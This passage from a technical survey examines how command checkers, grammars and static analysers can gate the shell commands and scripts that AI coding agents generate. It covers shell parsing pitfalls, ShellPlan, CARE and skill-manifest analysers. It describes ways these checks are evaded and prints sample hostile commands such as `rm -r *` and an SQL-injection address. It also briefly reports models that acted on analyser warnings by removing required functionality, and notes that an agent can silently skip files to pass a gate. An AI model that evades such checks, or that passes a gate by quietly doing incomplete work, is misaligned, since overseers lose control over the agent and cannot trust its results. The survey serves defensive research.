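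A list of forbidden features is therefore a weak basis for a gate. A checker that bans the word `eval` misses `f[key]` when `key` is `constructor`, and one that searches for `run(` misses `tools.clean(name)`. It is safer to list the constructs that the analyser has a sound rule for and reject every program that contains anything else. Program A needs rules only for variables, numbers, a counting loop, concatenation and a direct call to `run`. The list could also include a computed property name if the analysis can bound it, as with `opt[0-9]+`. Such a checker would reject many ordinary JavaScript programs, but a feature its designer forgot would cause a rejection instead of a gap in the check.

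## What the shell or server does with a conforming string

Once the inclusion check has passed, the operator knows that the program can send only strings in the target language T. But the operator wants to control the effects of those strings, and these depend on the shell, database or web server that receives them. Let Eff(w, σ) be the effects of sending the string w when the machine is in state σ, which includes its files and environment variables. The operator also needs to know that

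Eff(w, σ) is permitted for every w in T and every state σ that can occur.

Analysing the generated program cannot establish what the shell or server will do with a conforming string, because that depends on the target grammar and the receiver. If the operator wrote the grammar believing a certain string was one harmless command, but the shell splits it into two, the inclusion check can pass and the shell can still run a harmful command.

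### From text to arguments

The Open Group (2024) publishes the current edition of POSIX, the standard that most Unix shells follow at least in part. It sets out the stages by which a shell turns text into a running program. Consider the command

`ls $d *.txt > list`

in a directory with two text files, `notes.txt` and `todo.txt`, when the variable `d` holds the text `a b`:

| Stage | Effect on the example | What it depends on besides the text |
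|---|---|---|
| Splitting into words and commands | one command made of `ls`, `$d`, `*.txt`, `>` and `list` | aliases |
| Expansion | `$d` becomes `a b` | variables, home directories, the output of other commands |
| Field splitting | `a b` becomes two words | the variable `IFS`, which lists the separators |
| File-name patterns | `*.txt` becomes `notes.txt` and `todo.txt` | the files present, and a shell option |
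| Quote removal | none, as there are no quotation marks | nothing |
| Redirection | the shell opens `list` for the output | existing files, links and permissions |
| Program lookup | the shell finds a program called `ls` | functions, built-in commands, the variable `PATH` and the files in the directories it lists |

The program `ls` receives four arguments: `a`, `b`, `notes.txt` and `todo.txt`. If `IFS` were empty, it would receive three, because `a b` would stay a single argument. A grammar describes only the text of the command, which is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

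Even the first stage can depend on earlier commands. The standard requires a shell to run each complete command before it splits up the next one. Suppose a program sends two lines:

```
alias ls='ls -l'
ls
```

In a shell that follows the standard, the first line changes the meaning of the second, so a checker that parses both lines before either runs has to account for aliases or forbid them.

Expansion can run programs. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, define expansion precisely enough that their definition, Smoosh, also works as a shell. To expand `$(c)`, the shell creates a pipe (a channel between two processes) and starts a copy of itself that runs `c` and writes the output to the pipe. The original shell reads all the output, removes any final newlines and waits for the copy to finish. The shell expands a command's arguments before it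 starts the command, so `ls $(rm notes)` deletes the file before `ls` runs.

The shell doesn't look for new commands in the text an expansion produces. If `d` holds `notes; rm -r *`, then `ls $d` still runs only `ls`, because the shell has already divided the line into commands. But the shell does split the result of an unquoted expansion into words and replace any file-name patterns with matching names, so a variable can add arguments. In Program B, the semicolon is dangerous because JavaScript inserts the name before the shell reads the line.

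A variable can also do harm by being empty. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, discuss a faulty updater for the games platform Steam, which contained this line:

`rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*`

The variable normally held the directory of the old installation. When the script was started in certain ways, the variable was empty and the command became `rm -fr /*`, which deletes everything the user is allowed to delete. The command's text was the same in both cases before the shell substituted the variable, so a grammar of command strings can only permit both or forbid both.

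Shells also differ from one another. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant uses of "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined" in the 2017 edition of the standard. Bash supports an optional feature that expands `dir{0,1}` into the two words `dir0` and `dir1`, but Debian's default shell, dash, does not. Greenberg and Blatt compared Smoosh with seven existing shells and found bugs in four of them, as well as in the standard and its test suite. *ShellFuzzer* (Felici, Pozzi and Furia, 2024) generated valid and invalid scripts from grammars based on the standard. These scripts exposed eight previously unknown faults in the shell mksh, seven of which its maintainers confirmed. An operator therefore has to write the target grammar for the shell that will receive the strings, or permit only syntax that shells handle the same way.

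The target language for Program A, `ls( [a-z0-9]+)*`, avoids most of these problems. Its strings contain no dollar signs, tildes, stars, quotation marks or redirection symbols, so the shell has nothing to expand or redirect. The name `ls` could still resolve to an unintended program. An operator can prevent this by starting a new shell for each command, with a clean environment and a fixed `PATH` whose directories the generated program cannot write to.

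A grammar can safely allow a much wider range of file names if it requires single quotation marks around them, as in `ls( '[^']*')*`. The shell takes every character between these marks literally. The pattern excludes the single quotation mark itself, the only visible character that cannot appear between them.

### Each utility reads its own arguments

Quotation marks protect an argument only from the shell, which removes them before the program starts. `ls` therefore receives `-l` from both `ls -l` and `ls '-l'`, and treats it as an option in both cases. If a file is named `-l`, `ls *` may also pass that name to `ls` as an option.

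*ABASH* (Mazurak and Zdancewic, 2007) describes a more serious case from a real script, which ran a fixed piece of Perl code on a file that the user named. Perl's `-e` option runs the text that follows it as code, so a user could run their own code by giving a file name that started with `-e`, and quoting the name would not prevent this. The script should have put a marker before the name to end the list of options. Many utilities accept `--` or `-` as the marker, but only two of the 49 scripts that Mazurak and Zdancewic examined from public repositories used one.

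Utilities also parse options differently, so the target grammar needs separate rules for each one. Many let users combine short options, so that `-abc` means `-a -b -c`. `find` has its own system, and `tar` accepts options without a hyphen. A grammar that excludes hyphens therefore blocks options to `ls` but not to `tar`. If an operator replaced `ls` with `tar` in the target language for Program A, the language would permit `tar xf backup`, which unpacks an archive and may overwrite files.

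### Databases and web addresses

SQL dialects differ on where a quoted value ends. By default, MySQL treats a backslash inside a value as an escape character, while PostgreSQL treats it as ordinary text. The string `'a\'` is therefore a complete value in PostgreSQL, but in MySQL the value continues past the second quotation mark. A check for syntactic confinement that counts unescaped quotation marks must use the escaping rule of the database that receives the query. A query's effects also depend on what the database contains, since a query that appears only to read data may call a stored function that changes it.

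Browsers treat a backslash in a web address as a slash, but some other parsers don't, so the checker and the program's web library may extract different host names from the same string. The machine a host name leads to depends on the domain name system at the time of the request. The server can also reply with a redirect, which JavaScript's `fetch` follows by default, even to an address outside the target language. The operator can require the program to call `fetch` with the setting that turns redirects into errors.

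### Running the command that was checked

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the command checkers of production coding agents against Bash in November 2026 and found that the checkers and Bash interpreted some commands differently. In the design Li studied, the checker parses a command, and the shell then parses the same text again by its own rules. Li's remedy, ShellPlan, removes the second parse by running the checker's own version of the command.

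ShellPlan first compiles the text into a plan. It accepts only a strict subset of Bash, in which commands may follow one another, depend on one another's success or pass data through pipes. Each command in the plan has the form

⟨A, w₀ w₁ … wₙ, R⟩,

where A contains variable assignments, w₀ is the program's name, w₁ to wₙ are its arguments and R lists the redirections. The name must be fixed text. The arguments may contain variables, file-name patterns and smaller plans inside `$( )`. If the text contains anything else, ShellPlan runs none of it and refers the command to the developer.

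ShellPlan then checks every command in the plan, including nested ones. The policy must permit the program, and the arguments must fit a positive specification, which lists the utility's allowed options and limits how many other arguments it may take. ShellPlan refuses anything that isn't listed. Li wrote specifications for 20 common utilities. An earlier prototype without them admitted 32 of 55 attacks that worked through a utility's arguments, so removing the second parse was not enough.

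If the plan passes, ShellPlan does the shell's remaining work itself. It expands the variables and patterns, checks the resulting arguments again, and starts each program with `execve`, a system call that takes a program's path and a finished list of arguments.

Several of ShellPlan's checks deal with the state of the machine. The program file must be outside the workspace, because an attacker could have planted a substitute inside it. Before running the version-control program git, ShellPlan examines the repository's configuration, because settings there can make git start other programs. Read-only policies allow output redirection only to `/dev/null`, which discards whatever it receives. If a policy allows writing, ShellPlan checks the target in advance and again when it opens the file, in case another process has replaced a directory with a link in the meantime.

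### Two theorems and their assumptions

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. The first, single interpretation, covers both outcomes of the check:

- If ShellPlan cannot compile the text, or the plan fails the check, it starts none of the commands and opens none of the redirection targets.
- If the plan passes, every process that ShellPlan itself creates is either a command from the plan that has also passed the run-time checks, or one of a fixed set of read-only probes, such as the one that lists git's settings. No part of the text reaches a shell.

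The proof is by induction on how deeply the plans are nested.

The second theorem, effect containment, concerns what the programs do once they are running. It applies if every command in the plan uses a utility that has a specification. Any process that then starts is a command from the plan, a probe, or a helper program that trusted configuration calls for. Apart from files that such helpers write, the only files written are permitted redirection targets, temporary files that `sort` creates, and git's index, which some git commands refresh. This theorem needs two assumptions:

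- The inherited environment, the configuration outside the workspace and the programs outside it are trustworthy. The attacker controls only files in the workspace and text that the agent reads.
- Each utility behaves as its specification assumes. In particular, it parses its options in the same way, writes no files beyond the listed exceptions, and starts other programs only under trusted configuration.

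The second assumption is that the checker and the utility interpret the command the same way, as the checker and the shell must. Li tested this on 1,213 options of the installed utilities and found no disagreement about whether an option takes the next word as its value. An earlier round of testing had found nine disagreements. A new version of a utility could introduce others, so an operator would need to repeat the test after each update.

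The theorems limit which programs run and which files they write. Li leaves out attacks that use a permitted command to read private files outside the workspace, and attacks that overload the machine.

### What ShellPlan blocked, and what it cost

Li assembled 4,174 attack cases in six collections, counting only those that had a forbidden effect when Bash ran them. ShellPlan admitted none of them under read-only policies. Li then gave ten language models nine attack tasks and ten harmless tasks each:

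| | No check | ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 62 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 93 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| Ordinary development tasks among these | 53 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Tasks asking for unsupported syntax | 40 of 40 | 25 of 40 |

ShellPlan's checks added a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task. The six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 harmless tasks, including all 36 ordinary ones. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40, compared with 33 without a check. Li had designed most of the lost tasks to request features outside the subset, to test whether a model could find another way to do them.

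Recordings of real agents show that the share of steps ShellPlan admits depends heavily on how an agent writes its commands. In one set, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In the other it admitted none of 108, because that agent began every command with `cd`, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Li suggests tracking the current directory in the compiler.

Other limits are harder to remove. Test runners and build tools execute code from the project, so the second theorem doesn't cover them. When a policy allowed writing, ShellPlan failed to recognise one unusual arrangement of git's internal files and could write to them. ShellPlan also differed from Bash in two small ways. In one, a command inside `$( )` received no input where Bash would have given it data from a pipe. This makes the result wrong but doesn't bypass the check, because ShellPlan runs the plan it approved. The proofs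 cover the model and not every line of the program, and audits of two earlier versions found 14 security faults.

ShellPlan needs a finished command, so it would have to run at every sink in a generated program. A static checker can avoid the shell's second reading more simply by requiring programs to send a list of arguments instead of a command string. In Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, `execFile` takes such a list and by default starts no shell. If Program B used it, `notes; rm -r *` would reach `ls` as a single file name. The checker would still need to compare each argument with the utility's rules, because `ls` could treat a name that begins with a hyphen as an option.

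### When the program is itself a shell script

An agent may write a whole shell script with loops and functions, which ShellPlan plans don't contain. To check such a script before it runs, an analyser has to model how the shell will expand expressions whose values aren't yet known. Mazurak and Zdancewic's ABASH does this by abstract interpretation, focusing on how many words an expression may expand to.

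Each unknown piece of text has a label with two parts. One records whether a user may have influenced the text. The other is a subset of {0, 1, 2+}, the possible numbers of words. An unquoted variable with unknown contents has {0, 1, 2+}, and anything in double quotation marks has {1}, apart from a few special variables. When a script joins two pieces, ABASH combines their sets by

e₁ ⊕ e₂ = {max(n₁, n₂) | n₁ ∈ e₁, n₂ ∈ e₂}.

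For `$IMAGE/var/tmp`, ABASH combines the possible word counts {0, 1, 2+} and {1} to get {1, 2+}. It assumes that a programmer who joins pieces this way wants a single word, so it prints a warning. In one script for managing disk images, this expression followed `rm -rf`, and a user's argument determined part of `IMAGE`. If an administrator let users run the script with full privileges, a user could put a space in the argument and delete any file on the machine.

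ABASH also compares each command with a signature that lists the utility's options and arguments. A small program drafts these signatures from the manual pages. To handle a loop, ABASH first finds which variables the body assigns, then analyses the body again with those variables unknown. It treats the output of `$( )` as unknown text, ignores file-name patterns, and prints a warning at every use of `eval`.

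ABASH found real bugs in 20 of the 49 scripts from public repositories and gave spurious warnings for 11. It found no bugs in 60 startup scripts from Ubuntu Linux and gave spurious warnings for 11 of them. Mazurak and Zdancewic designed it to help programmers find mistakes and don't claim that it is sound.

The CoLiS project models the file system instead. Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues (2020) used it in *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* to check the scripts that Debian Linux runs with full privileges when it installs, updates or removes software. Their tool translates each script into a simpler language, also called CoLiS, in which word splitting is explicit. It then runs the result on a symbolic file system, which is a set of constraints on a tree of directories, files and links. Debian's policy fixes the scripts' arguments, so the variables have known values, but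 the initial state of the disk is mostly unknown.

Each utility has a specification that relates the tree before a command to the tree after it. The specification for `rm /etc/rancid/lg.conf` has two cases. If the path leads to a file, the new tree is the old one without that file. Otherwise, the command fails and the tree stays the same. The tool followed such cases through a script and found that one package's installation fails if a certain configuration file is actually a directory.

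Becker and colleagues applied the tool to 28,814 scripts from 12,592 packages. It translated 77% of the scripts it could parse, and failed on the rest mainly because of file-name patterns, special forms of variables and complicated redirections. Of 113,328 installation and removal scenarios, it ran 40% completely and 12% in part. The team reported 152 bugs, of which Debian's maintainers had fixed 96 when the paper appeared. By the time the team published *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts*, the maintainers had fixed more than two-thirds.

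Symbolic execution found only five of the 152 bugs. Simple checks of the scripts' text found 95, and searches for suspicious uses of options and redirections found another 34. Becker and colleagues proved that the symbolic interpreter covers every state a CoLiS program can reach within a fixed number of loop rounds, but they tested the translation from shell to CoLiS rather than proving it correct. The model also leaves out file permissions and other programs running at the same time.

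Checking an agent's script would require both kinds of model, since an unknown variable can determine which file a command deletes, as in the Steam updater. Lazarek and colleagues compare two attempted fixes to the updater that differ by one character. One is safe, and the other deletes files only when the path is the root directory. ShellCheck, the most widely used checker for shell scripts, matches patterns in the code and cannot distinguish the two.

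Lazarek and colleagues propose an analyser that tracks both variables and files. A language model would draft each utility's specification from its documentation, and the system would test the draft by running the utility in prepared environments. Regular languages would describe the text that passes between commands. For example, `grep '^desc'` keeps only lines that start with `desc`, so its type would be `.* → desc.*`. If the previous command outputs only lines that start with a capital letter, the intersection of those lines with `desc.*` is empty, and the analyser can report that nothing will get through. Where the analysis cannot settle a question, a monitor would check the text while the script runs. They illustrate the proposal on short scripts but report no measurements.

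## Checks on the commands and scripts of AI agents

Most checks that developers have built for AI agents examine finished commands. All eight production coding agents that Li studied in November 2026 check a finished command string and then pass it to a shell. Researchers have also proposed tools that analyse a whole program before it runs, but these mostly record what kinds of action the program can take and record little about the exact text of its commands.

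### Scoring a finished command

CARE, the guard by Liu and colleagues, checks one finished command at a time. It has no target grammar and computes a risk score instead. It first rewrites the command into a standard form without running anything, for instance by removing a wrapper that starts a second shell. It then parses the result and gives it four scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What raises it | Weight |
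|---|---|---|
| Meaning | a risky type of command, such as one that destroys files, or options that make a command riskier | 0.3 |
| Paths | writing to system files, or any access to files that hold secrets | 0.3 |
| Known patterns | a match with one of 139 rules, most of them from public catalogues of attack techniques | 0.3 |
| Structure | suspicious syntax, such as handing execution over to another program | 0.1 |

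The path score depends on what the command does with the file. Printing `/etc/os-release`, which describes the operating system, scores low. Adding a line to `/etc/profile`, which shells run at login, scores high.

CARE multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. It allows the command if the total is below 0.15, denies it if the total is 0.35 or more, and issues a warning in between. Liu and colleagues trace one command that starts a second shell and sets a script to run when that shell exits. The command's meaning score is 0.6, with a weight of 0.3, and its other scores are zero, so the total is 0.18 and CARE issues a warning. CARE sends such cases to a language model, which denied this one. If the evidence behind a warning is strong, for instance because the command reads a file of secrets, CARE denies the command without using the model.

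Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. They also tested a version that omits the language model and blocks every command that gets a warning. The last row comes from a separate test, described below.

| | Scores only | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked | 75.91% | 75.91% |
| Safe commands blocked | 1.82% | 0.91% |
| F1 score | 84.99% | 85.64% |
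| Mean time per command | 0.34 ms | 2.32 ms |
| Attack commands that ran successfully | 37.33% | 52.50% |

The F1 score combines the share of dangerous commands that CARE blocks with the share of blocked commands that are dangerous. The second share is very high here, so the F1 score looks good even though CARE let through about a quarter of the dangerous commands. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous, then in every 10,000 commands CARE would block 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 90 safe ones.

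For the last row, Liu and colleagues had a language model write 600 commands in response to attack prompts, and ran the ones that passed the guard in a sandbox. With no guard, 74.83% ran successfully. Adding the language model to CARE kept three safe commands from being blocked in the main test but let many more attacks through in this one, because the model allowed commands that the scores had flagged. They consider it a plausible reason that the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had written the attack commands. They recommend CARE without the language model where preventing harm matters most.

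Lowering the warning threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raises the share of dangerous commands blocked to 96.82%, but it also raises the share of safe commands blocked to 23.10%. A membership check doesn't have this trade-off, because it rejects every string outside the target language. But someone has to write the target grammar first, which is hard for an agent that may receive any task. CARE needs no grammar and rarely interferes with ordinary work. On 300 everyday shell tasks, it denied one command, and the agent completed 57.00% of the tasks, compared with 57.33% without a guard.

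CARE could check each of a generated program's commands as it reaches the sink. Checking the program in advance would require an upper bound on the score over every string the program could send, and CARE has no method for computing one. CARE also evaluates each command separately, so an attack spread over several harmless-looking commands is outside its scope.

### Checks that are exact and checks that guess

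A command can also be wrong by accident, for example because a language model invented an option that doesn't exist. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, presents a verifier for such mistakes, which also works on finished commands. It makes three checks:

1. Bash parses the command without running it.
2. The utility `which` looks for the program on the machine.
3. The verifier looks up each option in a list extracted from the program's help text and manual page.

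If the verifier can't extract any options for a program, it lets the command through. The benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 tools, divided equally among five groups:

| Group | Flagged by the verifier |
|---|---|
| Program doesn't exist | 100% |
| Malformed syntax | 100% |
| Invalid long option, such as `--name` | 91.6% |
| Invalid short option, such as `-x` | 91.6% |
| Valid command | 10.0% |

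The verifier catches 95.8% of the invalid commands. The first two checks alone catch half of them. All 198 false positives come from the third check, which flagged valid options that the verifier had failed to extract. For example, `grep` accepts the British spelling `--colour`, which a verifier may miss when it reads the help text.

This split determines what a gate should do with each result. If Bash can't parse a complete command, the command is certainly wrong, but if an option is missing from the list, the list may be incomplete. Althoubi therefore proposes that the first two checks block a command and that the third only prints a warning. The agent can then correct the command or continue.

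Some of the figures follow from the way Althoubi built the benchmark. He used `which` to confirm that the invented programs didn't exist and Bash's parser to confirm the syntax errors. The verifier runs the same tests, so it was bound to catch every command in those two groups. They contain half of the invalid commands, which is where the "half" comes from. Real mistakes may have a different mix. Althoubi also reduced the false positives to 7.0% by ignoring options with one hyphen and several letters. Detection on the benchmark couldn't have fallen as a result, because none of the invalid commands contained such an option. The only commands from a real model were 42 from one of Anthropic's Claude models, and all were valid, so they don't measure how many real mistakes the verifier would catch.

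The study assumes that nobody is trying to cause harm. `rm -r *` parses correctly, names an existing program and uses a real option, so it passes all three checks. Unlike a sound string analysis, which is reliable when it accepts a command, Althoubi's verifier is reliable when it rejects one. Its acceptance shows only that it found no mistake.

### Effects of the scripts in a skill

In May 2026, Metere proposed an analysis that checks the scripts inside agent skills. Each skill has a manifest that declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or contacting certain hosts. Before the agent loads a skill, the analyser is supposed to compute every effect the scripts could have and compare these effects with the manifest.

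Metere describes an effect as a pair (c, v), where c is a capability, such as `net.egress` for a network request or `fs.read` for reading a file, and v describes its target. The analyser uses a regular language for v if the target is a file path, a pattern if it is a host, an interval if it is a number, and top for anything else. The description of a script is a set of these pairs, and where two branches meet, the analyser takes the union of their sets. The empty set means "no effect", and the top of this lattice means "every effect".

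The most important rules are these:

| Construct | Effects the analyser records |
|---|---|
| `open(p, 'w')`, which opens a file for writing | an irreversible write, with the description of `p` |
| `requests.get(u)`, which fetches a web address | a network request, with the description of `u` |
| A loop | the effects of its body, widened until they stop changing |
| `eval`, `exec` or reflection | every effect, for the whole program |
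| Starting another program | every effect, unless that program is one of the skill's own scripts and the analyser has its effects |

The rule for `eval` is deliberately strict, consistent with the earlier conclusion that unseen code can do anything. Metere expects few well-made skills to use `eval`, and argues that the highest level of verification is the wrong goal for those that need it.

The soundness theorem concerns the computed effects Ê(p) of each script p and the set C_D of effects that the manifest permits. If

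Ê(p) ⊆ C_D for every script p,

then no run of any script has an effect outside C_D. The proof is by induction on the structure of the program. It relies on every rule covering everything its construct can do.

The rule for `requests.get` doesn't quite meet this condition. Like JavaScript's `fetch`, Python's `requests` library follows redirects by default, so the rule would have to check that the script turns them off, or record that the request may reach any host. Similarly, if the manifest permits every path that starts with `./.cache/`, it also permits `./.cache/../notes`, which is outside the cache. The permitted language has to exclude `..`, or the analyser has to resolve each path before comparing it.

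The rule for starting programs is sound but too coarse for checking commands. Program A passes its command to a shell, which is not one of the skill's scripts, so the analyser records every effect and rejects the program, whatever its string analysis has established about `cmd`. It rejects Programs B and C for the same reason. To accept Program A, the analyser would have to compare the command with a target grammar and then look up what `ls` does, as Li's ShellPlan does for finished commands.

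### The theorem and the published code

Metere's published implementation doesn't perform this abstract interpretation, but searches the text of Python, shell and JavaScript files with regular expressions and records an effect wherever one matches. For `eval`, `exec`, `new Function` and dynamic imports it records every effect, and Metere calls the result "conservative by construction".

An abstract interpreter assumes that a construct it has no rule for can have any effect, whereas a pattern scanner records no effect when it finds no match. The earlier example that reached JavaScript's `Function` through a computed property name, for instance, contained none of the words on Metere's list. The theorem relies on the interpreter's assumption. A scanner could be sound if it rejected every construct it didn't recognise, but Metere describes no such rule. The theorem therefore supports the design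 in theory but gives no assurance about the published scanner.

The implementation passes 53 unit tests. Some check that the patterns match as intended, and others cover separate parts of the system, such as digital signatures and the detection of altered files. These tests can't measure how many effects the scanner would miss in real skills, and Metere reports no trial on a collection of skills.

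The one worked example is a skill that downloads pages from `*.example.com`, caches them and summarises them. The analysis found that the script writes to the cache, although the manifest doesn't declare any writing. The finding is useful, but Metere attributes it to Semgrep, a general code-analysis tool that the published implementation doesn't require, so the example doesn't test the scanner either.

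SkillFortify, a second skill checker, has a similar gap. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proves a soundness theorem for the tool, which assigns one of four access levels (none, read, write or admin) to each of eight resources, including the network, the file system and the shell. SkillFortify doesn't track strings, and any shell command raises the shell's level to "write", so a skill that runs `ls` and one that runs `rm -r *` get the same description.

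SkillFortify also derives these levels from patterns in the skill's text. For example, a web address sets the network level to at least "read". Such a rule gives a lower bound on the access a skill uses, but the theorem needs an upper bound. If a skill contacts the network in a way that matches no pattern, its network level stays at "none". Bhardwaj partly accepts this point, writing that the guarantee covers only the behaviours in a catalogue that is "necessarily partial".

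On 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify caught 250 of the malicious ones and raised no false alarms, for an F1 score of 96.15%. That is a good result for a scanner of existing skills, but an attacker who can test new skills against the scanner would look for more like the 20 it missed. Bhardwaj also reports that adding information-flow analysis caught nothing the patterns had missed.

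### Programs that call tools

Other tools check the code around an agent's tool calls. *RubricRefine* (2026) includes a simple static checker for code that a language model writes to call tools. The checker parses the Python code and compares each call with the tool's documentation to find problems such as missing or undocumented parameters. It doesn't check whether the values are correct, so it accepts a call that passes `DROP TABLE users` to a database tool as long as the parameter has the right name.

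*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the code of the tools themselves. In its example, a tool writes text to a file, and the agent supplies both the text and the path. The tool's description doesn't mention that it also sends the length of the text to a service that collects usage statistics. Static analysis can find both effects by looking for calls to library functions that write files or use the network.

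If the policy allows writing only inside the workspace, static analysis alone has to reject the tool, even if every real call would stay within the workspace, because the path is unknown until the agent calls the tool. Program B has the same problem with its file name. Adam and colleagues ask the tool's developer to wrap each such operation in a small sandbox that checks the path when the tool runs, much like the run-time cast that Christensen and colleagues offered Java programmers. Static analysis then confirms that the tool always uses the sandbox and passes it the right policy. In preliminary experiments on one existing tool server, Adam and colleagues could verify where the code used sandboxes, and they found effects that the code had left unprotected.

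### The state of the evidence

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published evaluation of an automaton-based string analysis on code written by AI agents. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a paper on detecting agent programs that may repeat costly actions without limit, lists recent static analyses of agent systems. These cover workflow structure, data flow between tools, sandbox use and leakage of private data, and the paper describes none of them as a string analysis.

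The measurements on Java and PHP programs written by people are a weak substitute, because an agent's short scripts may build strings quite differently.

Researchers have tried ordinary static analysers, which search for known kinds of weakness and have no target grammar, on model-written code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that between 39% and 52% of the working programs these analysers flagged on one benchmark, RiskyPy, were false alarms, meaning the programs were secure. A grammar check would reject programs for different reasons, so its rate of false alarms may be quite different, but the result shows that false alarms can be common on this kind of code.

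### What a gate would probably accept and reject

The running example gives some idea of how a string-analysis gate would behave. Suppose that the gate describes strings with automata, follows JavaScript's conversion rules, uses the results of tests, and rejects any program that contains a construct it has no rule for. The target language is still `ls( [a-z0-9]+)*`. Working through some short programs by hand gives these verdicts:

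| Program | Verdict | Could it send a forbidden command? |
|---|---|---|
| Program A, with `n` at most 1,000 | accept | no |
| Program A, with no limit on `n` | reject, unless the analysis models the rounding of large numbers | no |
| Program B, which appends a name from a file | reject | yes |
| Program C, which tests the name first | accept | no |
| Program B, with the name restricted to `notes` or `todo` by a comparison | accept | no |
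| A loop that runs `ls` on every file in a directory | reject | yes, for instance if a file is called `notes.txt` |
| A program that runs `eval('cmd = "ls"')` before `run(cmd)` | reject, if the gate has no rule for `eval` | no |

The second and last rows are false alarms, and a programmer could avoid both with a small change to the code. The rejections of Program B and the directory loop are correct but may be a greater nuisance. The gate has to reject the loop even if the directory contains only files with simple names.

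Programs of this kind are probably common. An agent that already has the five names it needs can write five finished commands, so a program is most useful when the names come from a file, a directory or an earlier query. Anthropic's example with five sales regions would pass if the grammar permitted the five queries. A version that read the regions from a database would have to test each name to pass.

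Adding such a test usually takes one line, and the operator can ask the agent to do it. A person may ignore a false alarm about their code, but models tend to act on it. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, an analyser flagged code that made a server reachable over the network. The tasks required this, and the prompt told the models to put the task first, but they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases.

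A grammar gate could have the same effect. If the gate rejects the directory loop, the agent may add the test from Program C, which accepts only lower-case letters. The new program passes and runs, but silently skips `notes.txt`. Every command it sends is permitted, but the listing is incomplete, and the gate cannot detect this because it only compares commands with the grammar. To make the problem easier to notice, the gate could return the counterexample with the rejection, so that the agent can see which names caused it. The operator could also require the program to stop with an error when a name fails the test.

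A useful experiment would run the gate on programs that agents wrote for ordinary tasks and count how many it rejects, first as written and then after one attempt at repair. It should also check whether the repaired programs still perform their original tasks. The experiment would need several agents, because ShellPlan's results on recorded commands suggest how much agents' habits differ.

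## Checking at run time, constraining generation and typing the code

The gate rejects the directory loop even when every file in the directory has a simple name. A run-time check would avoid such false alarms. By the time a program reaches `run(cmd)`, the command is a finished string, and a parser can test it exactly against the target grammar without widening. Computing an over-approximation in advance can therefore look like wasted effort.

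### Testing each string at the sink

The objection is stronger when the target grammar is rich. No algorithm can decide inclusion in an arbitrary context-free language, but a general parser can decide whether a single string belongs to one, in time at most proportional to the cube of the string's length. An operator who tests finished strings can therefore permit commands nested inside `$( )` to any depth.

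Zhu and Zeller (2025), in *FLAT*, use such tests in Python. A programmer declares a grammar as the type of a variable, an argument or a result, and their tool adds code that parses the string when the program runs. In their example, a program takes the host name out of a web address and puts it into an SQL query. An attacker supplies the address

`https://localhost'); DROP TABLE users --/`

which would make the database delete a table. If the query's type permits only the insertion of a host name, the added code finds the mismatch and stops the program before it sends the query. (The grammar they print leaves out the quotation marks that the program puts around the host name, so it would stop every harmless query too. A mistake in this direction at least shows up on the first run.)

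When an untrusted agent writes the program, the test shouldn't depend on annotations in the code or on a tool that finds every sink. The operator can put the test inside `run`, in a process that the generated program cannot change. The test then checks every call to `run`, including the disguised call `tools.clean(name)` and any call made inside `eval`. If `run` is the only way out of the sandbox, no forbidden string can leave the program. A sound inclusion check gives no stronger guarantee about individual strings, and it is far more complex and rejects some harmless programs.

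What the run-time test lacks is advance notice. Suppose that the target language permits `rm` and `cp` with simple file names, and that a program replaces a report with a newer version:

```
run("rm report");
run("cp " + name + " report");
```

If `name` is `draft.txt`, the test refuses the second command because of the dot, but the first command has already deleted the report.

Similarly, someone who has to approve the program before it starts knows that any command it sends will follow the policy, but not which of the permitted commands to expect or whether a failed test will stop the program halfway. For Program A with a limit on `n`, static analysis shows that the commands all match `ls( dir[0-9]+)*` and that none of them will fail the test. Zhu and Zeller look for failures in advance by generating random inputs. With fifty random web addresses, they found that their program returned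 an empty host name for `http://w`, which has no slash after the host, but random testing can miss other failures.

### Proving some strings and testing the rest

The regular-expression casts of Christensen and colleagues combine the two kinds of check. Their Java library has three functions that take a string `s` and a pattern `r`. Møller, in *Class Strings*, documents what they do when the program runs, and BRICS's *Class RuntimeResolver*, from the Danish research centre behind the tool, documents how the analysis treats them:

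| Function | When the program runs | In the static analysis |
|---|---|---|
| `cast(s, r)` | returns `s` if it matches `r`, otherwise throws an exception | the result has the description `r` |
| `check(s, r)` | returns true or false | `s` is a sink to compare with `r` |
| `analyze(s, r)` | returns `s` | `s` is a sink to compare with `r` |

Suppose that an operator offers generated JavaScript a `cast` function like this one. Program B can then end with

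```
name = cast(name, "[a-z0-9]+");
cmd = cmd + " " + name;
run(cmd);
```

At the sink, the analysis describes the command as `ls( dir[0-9]+)* [a-z0-9]+`. This pattern lies within the target language, so Program B now passes. Only the name needs a test at run time, because the analysis has proved the rest of the command safe.

The agent could instead write `run(cast(cmd, "ls( [a-z0-9]+)*"))`. This also passes the inclusion check, but so would any program ending with this call, whatever `cmd` contained. The analysis therefore proves nothing about how the program builds its command, and the cast is equivalent to the run-time test. A narrow cast, close to where the outside text enters, makes the static result more informative.

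An early cast also helps prevent partial effects. In the program that replaces a report, the agent can cast `name` before the first command. The program then either stops before it has deleted anything or sends two permitted commands. The copy may still fail because the file doesn't exist, which no grammar can rule out. The directory loop can read all the file names and cast each one before running any commands. This reordering is impossible when a name comes from the output of an earlier command.

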